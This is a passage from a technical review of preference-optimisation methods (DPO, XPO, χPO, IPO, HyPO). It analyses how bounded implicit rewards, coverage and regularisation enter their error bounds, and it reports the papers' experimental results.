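Coverability can never exceed the number of policies or the number of responses, and it is small here because the class contains only two policies. For a rich class, coverability can equal the bound from the assumption. Suppose that π_ref gives M responses equal probability and that Π contains every policy the assumption permits. Then, for each response, some policy gives it probability e^(V_max/β)/M, provided that e^(V_max/β) is well below M. Summing over the M responses gives C_cov = e^(V_max/β), which is about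 10^43 at V_max = 1 and β = 0.01.

XPO's advantage therefore depends on structure in the policy class that V_max does not measure. Xie and colleagues expect coverability to be lower when the policies are highly correlated or spread their probability widely. Language models that share an architecture may well be highly correlated, but the paper does not estimate coverability for language models.

### Where the proof uses V_max

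Write J(π) for the regularised objective, and let

g(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − r(x,y)

be the error in the implicit reward of π, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. By definition, J(π) is the average of −g over responses from π. For the optimal policy, the corresponding error is −β log Z(x) for every response, so J(π_β) can be an average over any distribution of responses. Choosing π_ref gives

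J(π_β) − J(π) = β · E[log π − log π_β under π_ref] + E[g under π] − E[g under π_ref].

The last two terms together are the average gap error between a response from π and one from π_ref, which also appears in the offline analysis. The first term replaces the offline bound's gap error under π_β, which is hard to control because responses typical of π_β may never appear in the data. The first term involves only responses from π_ref, and the algorithm samples one every round. The optimism term in the loss is a sample estimate of the part of the first term that depends on π.

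By realizability, π_β is in the class, so the policy chosen in each round has a total loss no higher than that of π_β. This limits both the first term and the squared gap error on past comparisons. To relate past comparisons to the responses that the current policy will give, the proof treats a response as new until the probabilities that earlier policies gave it add up to C_cov · μ(y|x). Across all rounds, the policies place a total probability of at most 2C_cov on new responses. Past comparisons cover the other responses, and the remaining error grows only in proportion to C_cov · log T.

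V_max enters this argument in four places. It has the largest effect in the conversion from probabilities to rewards, the only place where it is multiplied by e^(2R_max). In that step, Xie and colleagues treat implicit reward gaps as at most V_max, although their assumption allows 2V_max. Correcting this changes only the constant. V_max also appears in the bounds on the gap error on new responses, which is at most 4V_max, and on the shortfall in the first round, before any data exist, which is at most 6V_max.

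The proof uses the assumption a fourth time to control the optimism term. Estimating the average of log π − log π_β from a sample of responses requires a bound on how much one response can contribute, and under the assumption this bound is 2V_max/β. Clipping the implicit reward gaps, which Huang and colleagues do to keep V_max out of the conversion, would not help here because the optimism term contains log π itself.

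Besides its role in the error bound, a bounded log ratio helps make XPO's training problem well defined, since the loss may have no minimum without such a limit. Suppose that a response from π_ref appears in one comparison and loses it. As its probability under π falls towards zero, its DPO loss also falls towards zero, while α log π(y'|x) falls towards minus infinity. A sufficiently flexible network could therefore lower the total loss without limit by suppressing this one response. If the response had won, the DPO loss would rise by about β for each unit drop in its log probability, which outweighs the optimism term when α is below β.

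### Log-linear policies

The theorem is most informative when V_max is not much larger than R_max. Xie and colleagues expect this to be true of log-linear policies, which have the form

π_f(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp((f(x,y) − V_f(x))/β).

Here f is a reward-like function, and V_f(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. The paper gives the full formula elsewhere, but its remark about V_max omits π_ref. The claim needs this factor because without it the log ratio would contain −log π_ref(y|x), which has no general upper limit.

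The claim is correct for functions of whole responses. If f lies between 0 and R_max, no implicit reward gap exceeds R_max. A bound on the gaps also bounds each implicit reward, so V_max ≤ R_max.

The log-linear form does not itself limit V_max, because any policy that gives positive probability to the same responses as π_ref has this form, with f equal to β times its log ratio to π_ref. The limit comes entirely from requiring f to stay between 0 and R_max, so applying the remark requires a developer to know the range of the true reward and be able to restrict the policy class to match it.

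The claim is less certain for models that generate one token at a time. The appendix defines f for each token and its preceding text, again with values up to R_max, and states that V_max ≤ R_max here too. But the log ratio of a response is a sum over its tokens, and each token can contribute almost R_max/β. For example, suppose R_max = 2.9 and β = 0.1. If π_ref gives the response's token a probability of one half at each position, and f is 0 for that token and 2.9 for every other, each token in the response contributes −2.83 to the implicit reward. A 200-token response then has an implicit reward of −566.

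The optimal policy avoids this accumulation because its f at each token equals the reward for that token plus the best value attainable afterwards. The intermediate values therefore cancel, and the sum is r(x,y) − β log Z(x). An arbitrary f need not have this property. For a general token-level class, the safe upper bound on V_max is R_max times the response length, which would multiply the error bound by up to 200 in this example.

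### The experiments

In May 2024, Xie and colleagues tested XPO on a fine-tuned version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. They ran three rounds, each with a large batch of comparisons labelled by another language model. The baseline was iterative DPO with the same set-up but no optimism term. They also evaluated an existing model whose developers had chosen the best and worst of eight responses to each prompt, four times as many as XPO used. The benchmarks included AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, which test chat and use automated judges, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

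| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.08 | 9.4 | 73.46 |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 27.33 | 24.9 | 72.93 |
| XPO, round 3 | 29.35 | 27.2 | 75.97 |
| Existing model, eight responses per prompt | 31.7 | 23.1 | 78.62 |

XPO finished 2.0 points ahead of iterative DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and 2.3 points ahead on Arena-Hard, after trailing slightly on both in the first round. Xie and colleagues caution that changing the random seed can shift chat win rates by 3 to 4 points, so these differences could be due to chance. The abstract of the version published at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2025 no longer mentioned empirical performance.

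The tested algorithm also differs from the one in the theorem. It drew both responses from the current policy, which Xie and colleagues warn about in their theoretical discussion, and their coverability bound does not apply to this version. They set α to 0.00001 in the first round, half that in the second and zero in the third, so the final round had no optimism term.

For stability, "Exploratory Preference Optimization" clips the log ratio to the interval from −500 to 500, but only in the optimism term, and cites the boundedness assumption as the motivation. With β = 0.1, a limit of 500 corresponds to V_max = 50, about 17 times the reward difference that produces a 95% preference. The clipping stops the optimism term from pushing a log ratio beyond the limit, but the policy's log ratios can still exceed it, so the experiments do not enforce the assumption.

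## Chi-squared Preference Optimization

XPO deals with poor coverage by asking annotators to compare new responses. A developer with a fixed dataset cannot do this and must keep the policy away from responses that the data barely cover. Huang and colleagues designed Chi-squared Preference Optimization (χPO) for this offline setting. It changes one function in the DPO loss, and its error bound depends on how well the data cover the policy to be matched, not the worst-covered policy in the class. The bound still contains V_max, but bounding the implicit reward restricts a policy far more under the new function than it does in DPO.

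### The new link function

Let z be the probability ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) of the preferred response and z' that of the rejected one. DPO's loss is −log σ(β log z − β log z'). χPO replaces the logarithm by

φ(z) = z + log z,

so the loss becomes −log σ(βφ(z) − βφ(z')), apart from a clip on the gap inside σ. A function that turns a probability ratio into a reward in this way is a link function. For very small ratios the two links almost agree, but a ratio of 100 gives 4.6 under the logarithm and 104.6 under φ. At the same β, a high implicit reward therefore requires a much smaller increase in probability.

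The new link comes from a different penalty. Where DPO's objective subtracts β times the KL divergence, χPO's subtracts β times the sum of the KL divergence and the chi-squared divergence, which for one prompt is

D(π ‖ π_ref) = ½ · Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · (z(y) − 1)².

Expanding the square gives D = (C(π) − 1)/2, where C(π) is the concentrability coefficient, so the chi-squared part directly penalizes poorly covered policies.

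To find the optimal policy, write the penalty as the sum of π_ref(y|x) · f(z(y)) over all responses. Raising the probability of y slightly changes the objective at the rate r(x,y) − β f'(z(y)). At the optimum this rate is the same for every response with positive probability, since otherwise moving probability from one response to another would improve the objective. Hence

r(x,y) = β f'(z(y)) + a term that depends only on x.

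The KL divergence has f(z) = z log z and f'(z) = log z + 1, which reproduces DPO. The chi-squared divergence has f'(z) = z − 1. Adding the two derivatives gives z + log z, and the prompt-only term cancels from reward differences as before.

The chi-squared penalty alone would not work, because its optimal policy can give a response zero probability. Suppose π_ref gives each of two responses half the time and β = 0.1. A reward gap of 1 would require the two ratios to differ by 10, but they sum to 2, so the optimal policy always gives the better response, as it does for every gap above 0.2. Such a policy does not determine the reward, so DPO's substitution fails. The logarithm in φ keeps every probability positive because it falls to minus infinity as z approaches zero. With the mixed penalty, the optimal policy gives the worse response 4.1% of the time for a reward gap of 0.5 and 0.034% of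 the time for a gap of 1, so different reward gaps give different policies.

Huang and colleagues prove the same guarantee, up to a constant, for z + γ log z with any γ in (0, 1], so the KL part can be arbitrarily small. They add that γ may still matter in practice because it affects V_max and whether the policy class contains the optimal policy.

### The assumption and the error bound

The theorem assumes realizability, now for the optimal policy under the mixed penalty, and bounded implicit reward gaps. For every policy in Π, every prompt and every two responses with ratios z and z',

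| βφ(z) − βφ(z') | ≤ V_max, where V_max ≥ R_max.

Write s for the statistical error V_max · e^(2R_max) · √(log(|Π|/δ)/n). With probability at least 1 − δ, the trained policy's expected reward falls short of that of any comparison policy π* by at most a constant times

s · √C(π*) + β · C(π*) + s²/β.

The first term is the error in the learned reward on responses that π* gives. The second is bias, which arises because the penalty makes χPO undervalue π* in proportion to its concentrability coefficient. The third bounds overoptimisation. Raising β increases the second term and reduces the third. V_max appears in the first term and, squared, in the third.

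Setting β = s/√C(π*) makes all three terms equal, for a total of 3s · √C(π*), but it requires knowing the coefficient of the policy to be matched. A developer who doesn't know it can set β = s, which gives at most 3s · C(π*) for every comparison policy at once. The number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy then grows with the square of the coefficient instead of in proportion to it. Huang and colleagues show that when a bounded reward class generates the policies, some β achieves the better rate for all comparison policies at once, but they know of no way to find it from data.

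### Why the trained policy's coverage drops out

A policy's implicit reward r̂ is now βφ(z). As with DPO, the trained policy π is the exact optimum of the mixed objective when r̂ supplies the rewards, so its shortfall against π* in true reward is at most

E[r − r̂ under π*] + penalty(π*) + E[r̂ − r under π] − penalty(π).

After centring on responses from π_ref, the two reward errors are at most a · √C(π*) and a · √C(π), where a is a constant times s. In the DPO analysis, the bound on the second error depended on the largest coefficient of any policy in the class.

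Here the penalty on π offsets the error. The chi-squared part alone is β(C(π) − 1)/2, which grows in proportion to C(π), while the error grows only with the square root of C(π). The error therefore exceeds the chi-squared part by at most a²/(2β) + β/2, however badly the data cover π. A KL penalty cannot achieve this, because the KL divergence is at most log C(π), which grows more slowly than the square root. The table compares the three quantities for a = β = 0.1.

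| C(π) | Possible reward error | Chi-squared penalty | Largest possible KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 4.95 | 0.46 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 500 | 0.92 |

Theorists call this pessimism in the face of uncertainty, the offline counterpart of XPO's optimism. χPO needs no separate estimate of uncertainty because the probability ratio measures how large errors in the learned reward can get outside the data.

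The published proof wrongly assumes that the KL divergence never exceeds D. For example, a policy that always gives one of two equally likely responses has a KL divergence of 0.69 and a D of 0.5. The KL divergence is at most 2D, as Huang and colleagues state elsewhere, so correcting the error only changes the constant in the bias term.

### Does a bounded range assume full coverage?

Under the new link, bounded gaps imply that every probability ratio is at most 1 + V_max/β. As before, some response has a ratio of at most 1, so its φ is at most 1. By the assumption, φ(z) is then at most 1 + V_max/β for every other response. Any ratio z above 1 is smaller than φ(z), so it satisfies the same bound. Under DPO's logarithmic link, the same reasoning gives only a bound of e^(V_max/β).

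| β, with V_max = 1 | Largest ratio, χPO | Largest ratio, DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.7 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 22,026 |
| 0.05 | 21 | 485 million |
| 0.01 | 101 | 2.7 × 10^43 |

The limit is one-sided. A χPO policy may still reduce a response's probability by a factor of roughly e^(V_max/β), but this does not harm coverage, which suffers only when a policy favours responses that π_ref rarely produces.

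If no ratio exceeds 11, the data cover every policy in the class reasonably well, so the assumption seems to exclude the poorly covered policies that the theorem is meant to handle. Huang and colleagues reply that the optimal policy under the mixed penalty already obeys the limit. True reward gaps never exceed R_max, so its ratios never exceed 1 + R_max/β, and one could delete every policy with larger ratios and still satisfy realizability. As with DPO, the assumption also holds automatically for a class built from bounded reward functions. Knowing a bounded class that contains the true reward is a mild requirement and places no condition on coverage.

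This defence does not work for DPO, because DPO's optimal policy can have ratios as large as e^(R_max/β). Raising β would limit the ratios but would also hold the policy close to the reference.

The theorem also gives a stronger bound than inserting the limit on the ratios into an all-policy bound. That approach leaves a bias of β · C(π*) and an error of about s · √(V_max/β). Even with the best choice of β, their sum shrinks only as n^(−1/3), so halving the error takes eight times as many comparisons, rather than four times as many under the theorem.

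This defence leaves a practical limitation, because the ratios are between probabilities of whole responses. Huang and colleagues show that the theorem applies unchanged to token-by-token generation if each complete response counts as a single action. But if a comparison policy has a coefficient of 1.05 at each of 200 token positions, whatever the preceding text, its coefficient for the whole response is 1.05^200, or about 17,300. A guarantee that depends on C(π*) may therefore be uninformative for a policy that differs only slightly from the reference at every token.

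### An example with four responses

A small example by Huang and colleagues shows that a bounded implicit reward does not by itself protect DPO. The example has one prompt, four possible responses and n = 100 comparisons. The reference policy gives a mediocre response 50% of the time, each of two rare responses 0.5% of the time, and a bad response the remaining 49% of the time. The mediocre response has reward 0.5. One rare response has reward 1 and the other 0, but the reward class contains two functions that disagree about which is which.

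The probability that neither rare response appears among the 200 samples is 0.99^200, or 13%. In that case, the two reward functions fit the data equally well, and training may pick the wrong one. If it does, DPO and χPO at β = 0.1 convert the same wrong reward into the following policies.

| Response | π_ref | True reward | Fitted reward | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.401 | 0.934 |
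| Rare, good | 0.005 | 1 | 0 | 0.00003 | 0.0004 |
| Rare, bad | 0.005 | 0 | 1 | 0.596 | 0.029 |
| Common, bad | 0.49 | 0 | 0 | 0.003 | 0.037 |

A policy that always gives the mediocre response earns 0.5 and has a concentrability coefficient of only 2. DPO earns 0.201, which is 0.299 less than this policy and also less than the 0.255 earned by the untrained reference policy. χPO earns 0.467, a loss of 0.033 against the same baseline. No implicit reward gap exceeds 1 for either method, so both satisfy the assumption with V_max = R_max = 1. The concentrability coefficient is nonetheless 71 for the DPO policy and 1.9 for the χPO policy.

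In this example, DPO also lowers the probability of both responses that appear in the data. Several groups have seen the preferred and rejected responses both become less likely in real training runs. The cause in this example is extrapolation. The restricted reward class assigns a high reward to a response that no annotator has seen, so probability shifts to that response from the others. χPO instead raises the probability of the mediocre response.

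A larger β helps DPO here, lowering its loss to about 0.08 near β = 0.22, but χPO's lowest loss is about 0.02, near β = 0.07. To show that tuning β does not fix DPO in general, Huang and colleagues add a second prompt on which the good response is only slightly better than the rest, so a large β leaves DPO too close to the reference policy. They prove that for every β, with some fixed probability, DPO's loss is then at least a constant divided by log n. Halving this bound requires squaring n, the number of comparisons, for instance from 100 to 10,000. χPO's loss shrinks as 1/√n. Both results depend on ties breaking the wrong way, so they describe the worst case, not a typical run.

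### Adding a supervised loss to DPO

Another way to make DPO pessimistic keeps the logarithmic link and adds a term that rewards the policy for imitating responses in the data. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, derive such a method from a contest between a policy and an adversary. The adversary picks a reward function that fits the comparisons well but gives the policy a low value relative to a baseline, and the policy maximises its value against that choice. If the order of the two choices does not matter, the problem reduces to minimising

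DPO loss + ηβ · (average of −log π(y|x) over baseline responses),

where η sets the strength of the pessimism. The baseline responses can be the preferred ones in the dataset, which makes the extra term an ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss. It is XPO's optimism term with the sign reversed.

Liu and colleagues use a comparison in which response a beats response b, while a third response c never appears. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of π(b) to π(a). Driving π(b) to zero minimises the loss but leaves the split between a and c undetermined, so DPO may return a policy that gives c half the time. The supervised term removes this ambiguity by favouring a.

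Their error bound contains no V_max. It assumes instead that every function in the reward class takes values between 0 and a constant R, and its main term is proportional to

(1 + e^R)² · (K² + 1) / √n,

where K measures how far reward errors on the data can grow under the comparison policy. K is at most √C(π*) when the data and the baseline responses both come from π_ref, so the dependence on coverage is like that of χPO with an untuned β.

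The absence of V_max is less of an advantage than it seems, because in practice developers train a network directly, and its implicit rewards take the place of the reward class. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (Chen, Li et al., 2025) makes this substitution explicit. A bound of R on the class means that no policy the network can represent has an implicit reward gap above R, which is the V_max assumption with V_max = R. The policy in the three-response illustration violates this assumption because it gives response b zero probability.

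Swapping the order of the two choices is valid if the reward class is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members, or satisfies a somewhat weaker condition of the same kind. Averaging two implicit rewards corresponds to taking the geometric mean of the two policies and rescaling it, so the policy class would have to contain the rescaled geometric mean of any two of its policies. Linear reward models meet this condition, but neural networks with a fixed architecture generally do not.

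Huang and colleagues use their four-response example to show that the condition is needed. When neither rare response appears in the data, the two candidate policies are mirror images and have the same supervised loss. The extra term cannot favour either one, however heavily it is weighted, so the method can lose the same 0.299 as plain DPO. If the class is made convex, it also includes the average of the two reward functions, which gives both rare responses 0.5. This average fits the data equally well and has the lowest supervised loss. The resulting policy gives the mediocre response 97% of the time and loses only 0.003. The supervised term can therefore work very well, but only if the class allows a suitably cautious policy.

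Chen, Li and colleagues combine the supervised term with a penalty on response length and an adjustable noise term for each comparison. The noise terms absorb labels that look wrong. Their theorem also requires a convex class with rewards between 0 and R. Their bound has a factor of 3 + e^R, a lower power than in the bound of Liu and colleagues. They tested the parts separately on a 7-billion-parameter model, measuring length-controlled win rates against a version of GPT-4.

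| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Reference model | 4.92% |
| DPO | 6.29% |
| DPO with supervised term | 5.50% |
| DPO with noise terms | 7.04% |
| DPO with length penalty | 7.30% |
| All three additions | 7.61% |

The supervised term alone did worse than plain DPO. The differences are small and the table includes no measure of random variation, so the experiment provides little evidence for or against pessimism.

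### A two-stage method without V_max

An explicit reward model can remove V_max from the bound. Huang and colleagues analyse a two-stage method related to χPO that first fits a reward model with values between 0 and R_max, then uses reinforcement learning to maximise the learned reward minus a chi-squared penalty. This method does not need χPO's KL term because it does not recover a reward from the policy. Its error bound has the same three terms as χPO's, with R_max in place of V_max and the size of the reward class in place of |Π|. Two more terms account for the sampling of prompts in the second stage and imperfect optimisation. Developers can shrink the prompt-sampling term with cheap unlabelled prompts.

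Limiting an explicit reward to a known range is routine, but doing the same to each implicit reward βφ(z) could remove the optimal policy from the policy class, because the implicit reward differs from the true one by an unknown amount that depends on the prompt. Bounding the difference in implicit reward between two responses to the same prompt avoids that problem, but would require checking every pair of responses for every policy.

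Even with a reward model, the penalty can be very large for some policies, which would make an estimate from a finite set of prompts unreliable. The method therefore replaces z in the penalty with z/(1 + ηz), which never exceeds 1/η. The theorem allows η up to β/(8R_max). With β = 0.1 and R_max = 1, the largest allowed η caps the penalised ratio at 80, well above the 11 that an optimal policy could need. This version loses DPO's main convenience because it needs a second model and reinforcement learning.

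V_max also matters less in an iterative version of χPO for preferences that do not follow the Bradley–Terry model. For such preferences, Huang and colleagues prove that no offline method can achieve a single-policy guarantee in general. Their algorithm fits a preference model to the n comparisons and then updates the policy over T rounds on m unlabelled pairs of responses. V_max multiplies only an error that shrinks as 1/√m, so more unlabelled pairs can compensate for a large V_max. However, V_max may have to be very large, because it bounds a quantity that includes about T times the difference between two policies' implicit reward gaps. With 1,000 rounds, a difference of 0.1 requires a V_max of about 100.

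### Square loss for corrupted or private labels

χPO inherits DPO's logarithmic loss, which has no upper limit. One mislabelled comparison can therefore have a large effect if the policy was confident of the opposite answer. Zhou, Wu and colleagues, in *SquareχPO* (2025), keep the link z + log z but replace the logarithmic loss by the squared difference between the predicted preference probability and the label, which is 0 or 1. This loss never exceeds 1.

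They consider annotators whose labels come from an arbitrary source with probability α, and a privacy scheme that randomly flips labels before anyone stores them. The flipping probability is 1/(1 + e^ε), so a smaller ε gives more privacy. If corruption happens before the privacy step, the shortfall is at most a constant times

(V_max/R_max) · e^(2R_max) · √C(π*) · ( c · √(log(|Π|/δ)/n) + √α ),

where c = (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1), or about 2.2 at ε = 1. If corruption happens afterwards, √α becomes √(αc), which is larger.

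Zhou and colleagues keep both of χPO's assumptions, including the bound of V_max on implicit reward gaps. Their square loss limits the influence of a label, but not the policy's implicit reward. V_max also multiplies the √α term, which more data cannot reduce. With a corruption rate of α = 1%, R_max = 1 and C(π*) = 2, that term is about 1.0 when V_max = 1 and 10 when V_max = 10, before multiplying by an unstated constant. Since no policy can fall short by more than 1 when R_max = 1, the guarantee is only informative at much lower corruption rates.

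### Summarisation experiments

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries, using a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. GPT-4o judged the models' summaries against those in the fine-tuning data on 512 prompts. The table gives average win rates over three random seeds, with standard errors.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
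| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

At the usual DPO setting, β = 0.05 and one pass over the data, the two methods are indistinguishable. χPO does better when training runs longer or regularisation is weaker, where overoptimisation should be worst. At β = 0.005, DPO's summaries almost never win, while χPO's win rate stays near 50%. χPO also keeps the KL divergence from the reference model much lower at the same β. Part of the gap at low β is expected because χPO adds a second penalty, which makes its regularisation stronger at any given β. The experiment supports the claim that χPO is less sensitive to β and training time, but it does not show that a well-tuned χPO model beats a well-tuned DPO model.

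Most of the runs also used a different link from the theorem's. Large probability ratios made training unstable, so Huang and colleagues used z^α + γ log z and searched over α = ¼ or 1 and γ = 0.1 or 1. DPO had no such extra parameters to tune. The settings they list appear to give 1 + α instead of α. If so, only the χPO run with β = 0.05 and two passes used z + log z, and the others used the fourth root of z. They say the weaker link also has a single-policy guarantee, with a slower rate, but do not write out the proof.

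They also capped the first part of the link at e^20. At β = 0.05, this allows implicit rewards of up to about 24 million, so the cap prevents numerical overflow but is too large to provide a useful V_max.

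## Preference data that drive DPO's implicit reward to infinity

When the implicit rewards in a policy class are unbounded, V_max and the error bound are infinite, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The trained policy may still be good. Suppose π_ref gives a bad response a probability of 0.1%, and training reduces that probability to zero and rescales the others. The log ratio for that response is minus infinity, but the KL divergence from π_ref is only 0.001 and the expected reward rises slightly.

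DPO's implicit reward gap can become infinite either because all the comparisons favour the same response or because they leave some responses out. These two cases pose different risks to the policy's quality.

### Comparisons that all favour the same response

Suppose a prompt x has two responses, y and y', and y wins every comparison between them. The DPO loss is then log(1 + e^(−g)), where g is the implicit reward gap. The loss falls towards zero as g rises but never reaches it, so no finite gap minimises the loss. The log ratio of y is at most −log π_ref(y|x), so g can grow without limit only if π(y'|x) tends to zero.

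Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues made this argument in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024, first posted as a preprint in October 2023). They stress that the result is the same for every β. The gap g is β times the difference between the two log ratios, so β only changes how far the policy must move to reach a given loss. A loss of 0.01 requires g = 4.6, which is a log-ratio difference of 46 at β = 0.1 and 4.6 at β = 1. In both cases, further training lowers the loss and the policy approaches the same limit.

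If y wins a share p of the comparisons and p is below 1, the loss is smallest when the implicit reward gap g is log(p/(1 − p)), which is 1.4 for p = 80% and 4.6 for p = 99%. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) state the general result in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* for predictors that can assign any gap to any pair. When p = 1, the minimising gap is infinite.

Small datasets often have p = 1 even when annotators would not always prefer the same response. Suppose the true preference for y is 80%, which is a reward difference of only 1.4. The chance that all comparisons of this pair agree is 100% with one comparison, 52% with three, 33% with five and 11% with ten. The data can therefore drive the implicit reward gap to infinity even when R_max is finite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues expect the problem to be worst for language models, where there are so many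 possible prompts and responses that a dataset can compare each pair only a few times.

With more than two responses to a prompt, the loss has no minimum if the responses divide into two groups and one group won every comparison with the other. Raising all the implicit rewards in the winning group by the same amount lowers the loss on those comparisons and does not change the reward gap in any other comparison. Statisticians call such data separable. Circular preferences among three responses are not separable, even with only one comparison per pair. If every response appears in just one comparison, the data are always separable.

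Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested DPO on three responses with one comparison of each pair, in which a beat both b and c, and b beat c. After 18,000 training steps, the policy always gave a, at every β they tried. They also report, from a second run, that DPO gives zero probability to a response that never wins. The dataset they print for that run contains one win each for a and b and no comparison with c, so the loss has no gradient with respect to c's score and the dataset cannot produce this result. The claim holds for a response that loses at least one comparison and wins none, because it forms the losing group by itself.

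### When separable data produce a bad policy

In the example with the 80% preference, suppose π_ref gives each response half the time. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy π_β then favours the better response by about a million to one. In 80% of cases, the only comparison has the correct winner, and DPO's limiting policy always gives the better response. This is almost exactly what π_β does, so the infinite gap is harmless. In the other 20% of cases, the annotator picked the worse response, so DPO's limiting policy always gives that response and loses the full reward difference of 1.4.

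When β is larger, the overshoot noticeably lowers the regularised objective even if the label is correct. At β = 1, π_β gives the better response only 80% of the time and scores 0.92 on this objective. A policy that always gives the better response scores 0.69, because its larger KL penalty outweighs its higher expected reward.

These examples have two responses, each with a large probability, but a language model may give a 200-token response a probability of e^(−100), and reducing that to zero has no noticeable direct effect on what the model writes. Any effect on quality comes from the shared weights, because a gradient step that makes one response less likely also changes the probabilities of many others. The separable-data argument does not determine which responses become more likely, so it is not enough to predict whether quality falls.

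Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues use the same argument to explain why RLHF may be more robust than DPO. The ideal reward gap for separable data is also infinite in RLHF, but developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its rewards finite. The KL penalty in the second stage can then hold the policy near π_ref, a protection that DPO lacks.

### What early stopping changes

No training run lasts long enough to reach an infinite gap. Suppose gradient descent adjusts the scores of the two responses separately, starting from π_ref, and let t be the number of steps times the step size. The gap then grows at the rate 2β²/(1 + e^g), so

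g + e^g = 1 + 2β²t.

Once the gap g is large, it grows like the logarithm of t. At β = 0.1, the gap is 4.6 when t = 5,000 and 5.3 when t = 10,000, and each further doubling of t adds about 0.7. Early stopping can therefore keep the range moderate in practice.

The gap at which training stops depends on t and β and hardly at all on how strongly annotators prefer y. A 60% preference and a 99.9% preference produce the same gap if each pair is compared once and y wins both times. Early stopping also fits poorly into the theorems, which assume a policy class that is fixed in advance and contains π_β, because the policies reachable in t steps may not include π_β. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as an extra safeguard but prefer to change the objective. Their identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses a squared loss with a finite target for each gap.

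### Responses that the data leave out

DPO can also reach an infinite implicit reward when the true reward is bounded and no comparison is one-sided. Song and colleagues prove this with three responses. The reference policy gives y₁ and y₂ some probability and never gives y₃, so y₃ never appears in the data. Shift the true rewards by a constant so that the optimal policy is π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β), and suppose that the trained policy satisfies

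β log(π(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)) = r(y₁) − ε and β log(π(y₂)/π_ref(y₂)) = r(y₂) − ε.

Both implicit rewards are too low by the same amount, ε, so the gap between them is correct and the expected DPO loss is minimal. But the probabilities of y₁ and y₂ now sum to e^(−ε/β) instead of 1, and the rest goes to y₃. At β = 0.1, y₃ gets a probability of 9.5% when ε = 0.01 and 63% when ε = 0.1. Because π_ref gives y₃ zero probability, the KL divergence is infinite and the regularised objective is minus infinity.

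A real language model assigns every response some probability, so these infinities become large finite numbers. Suppose y₃ has 200 tokens with an average log probability of −5 each under π_ref. If a policy generates y₃ 9.5% of the time, the implicit reward of y₃ is 99.8. y₃ then adds about 95 to the KL divergence, which lowers the regularised objective by 9.5, more than three times the reward difference that corresponds to a 95% preference. A response this improbable under a competent reference model is likely to be nonsense.

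Missing coverage can produce both an infinite range of implicit rewards and a bad policy, but the policy can be bad even when the range is finite. In the four-response example by Huang and colleagues, DPO moved most of the probability to a bad response even though no implicit reward gap exceeded 1.

RLHF avoids Song and colleagues' counterexample because its KL penalty covers the policy's own responses, so it applies to y₃ as soon as the policy starts to give it. Suppose also that the learned reward r̂ lies between −R' and R'. The trained policy must do at least as well as π_ref on the learned objective, where π_ref has no penalty, so

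β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ E[r̂ under π] − E[r̂ under π_ref] ≤ 2R'.

With R' = 1 and β = 0.1, the KL divergence is at most 20. This argument also assumes a bounded reward, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model with unbounded outputs could fail in the same way. They consider the assumption reasonable for RLHF because developers routinely clip or normalise a reward model's outputs. They see no similarly natural restriction on a class of DPO policies.

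### Adding a KL penalty to DPO

Song and colleagues would ideally remove from the policy class every policy whose KL divergence exceeds 2R'/β, and then run DPO on the rest. Nobody can filter a neural network's policies in this way, so their method, Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), minimises

DPO loss + λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

At each step, HyPO computes the DPO loss on a batch of existing comparisons. It then samples new responses from the current policy and lowers the probability of each one in proportion to its log ratio. These responses need no labels or reward model. Developers have to tune λ because they do not know R', and generating text makes training slower than with DPO.

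In 2024, Song and colleagues tested HyPO on summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge. They trained each model for one pass over the data with three random seeds. The table gives means and standard deviations.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% ± 2.5 | 44.9 ± 1.3 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% ± 2.4 | 27.1 ± 2.3 |
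| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% ± 0.4 | 69.0 ± 3.1 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% ± 1.9 | 49.0 ± 4.2 |

The summaries had at most 53 tokens, so a KL divergence of 69 means an average log ratio of at least 1.3 per token. A typical token was therefore at least 3.7 times as likely under the trained model as under the reference model. For each model size, the method with the lower KL divergence also had the higher win rate. This pattern does not hold across sizes, since the larger DPO model had the highest KL divergence and still beat the smaller DPO model.

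The results were less clear for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model, in which Song and colleagues trained only the last four layers. On MT-Bench, a chat benchmark scored out of 10, DPO lowered the average from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. On AlpacaEval 2, HyPO's length-controlled win rate was 30.7%, compared with 28.4% for DPO and 26.0% for the starting model. Both methods lowered the GSM8K score by about one point. HyPO's win rate on summaries was also below published RLHF results.

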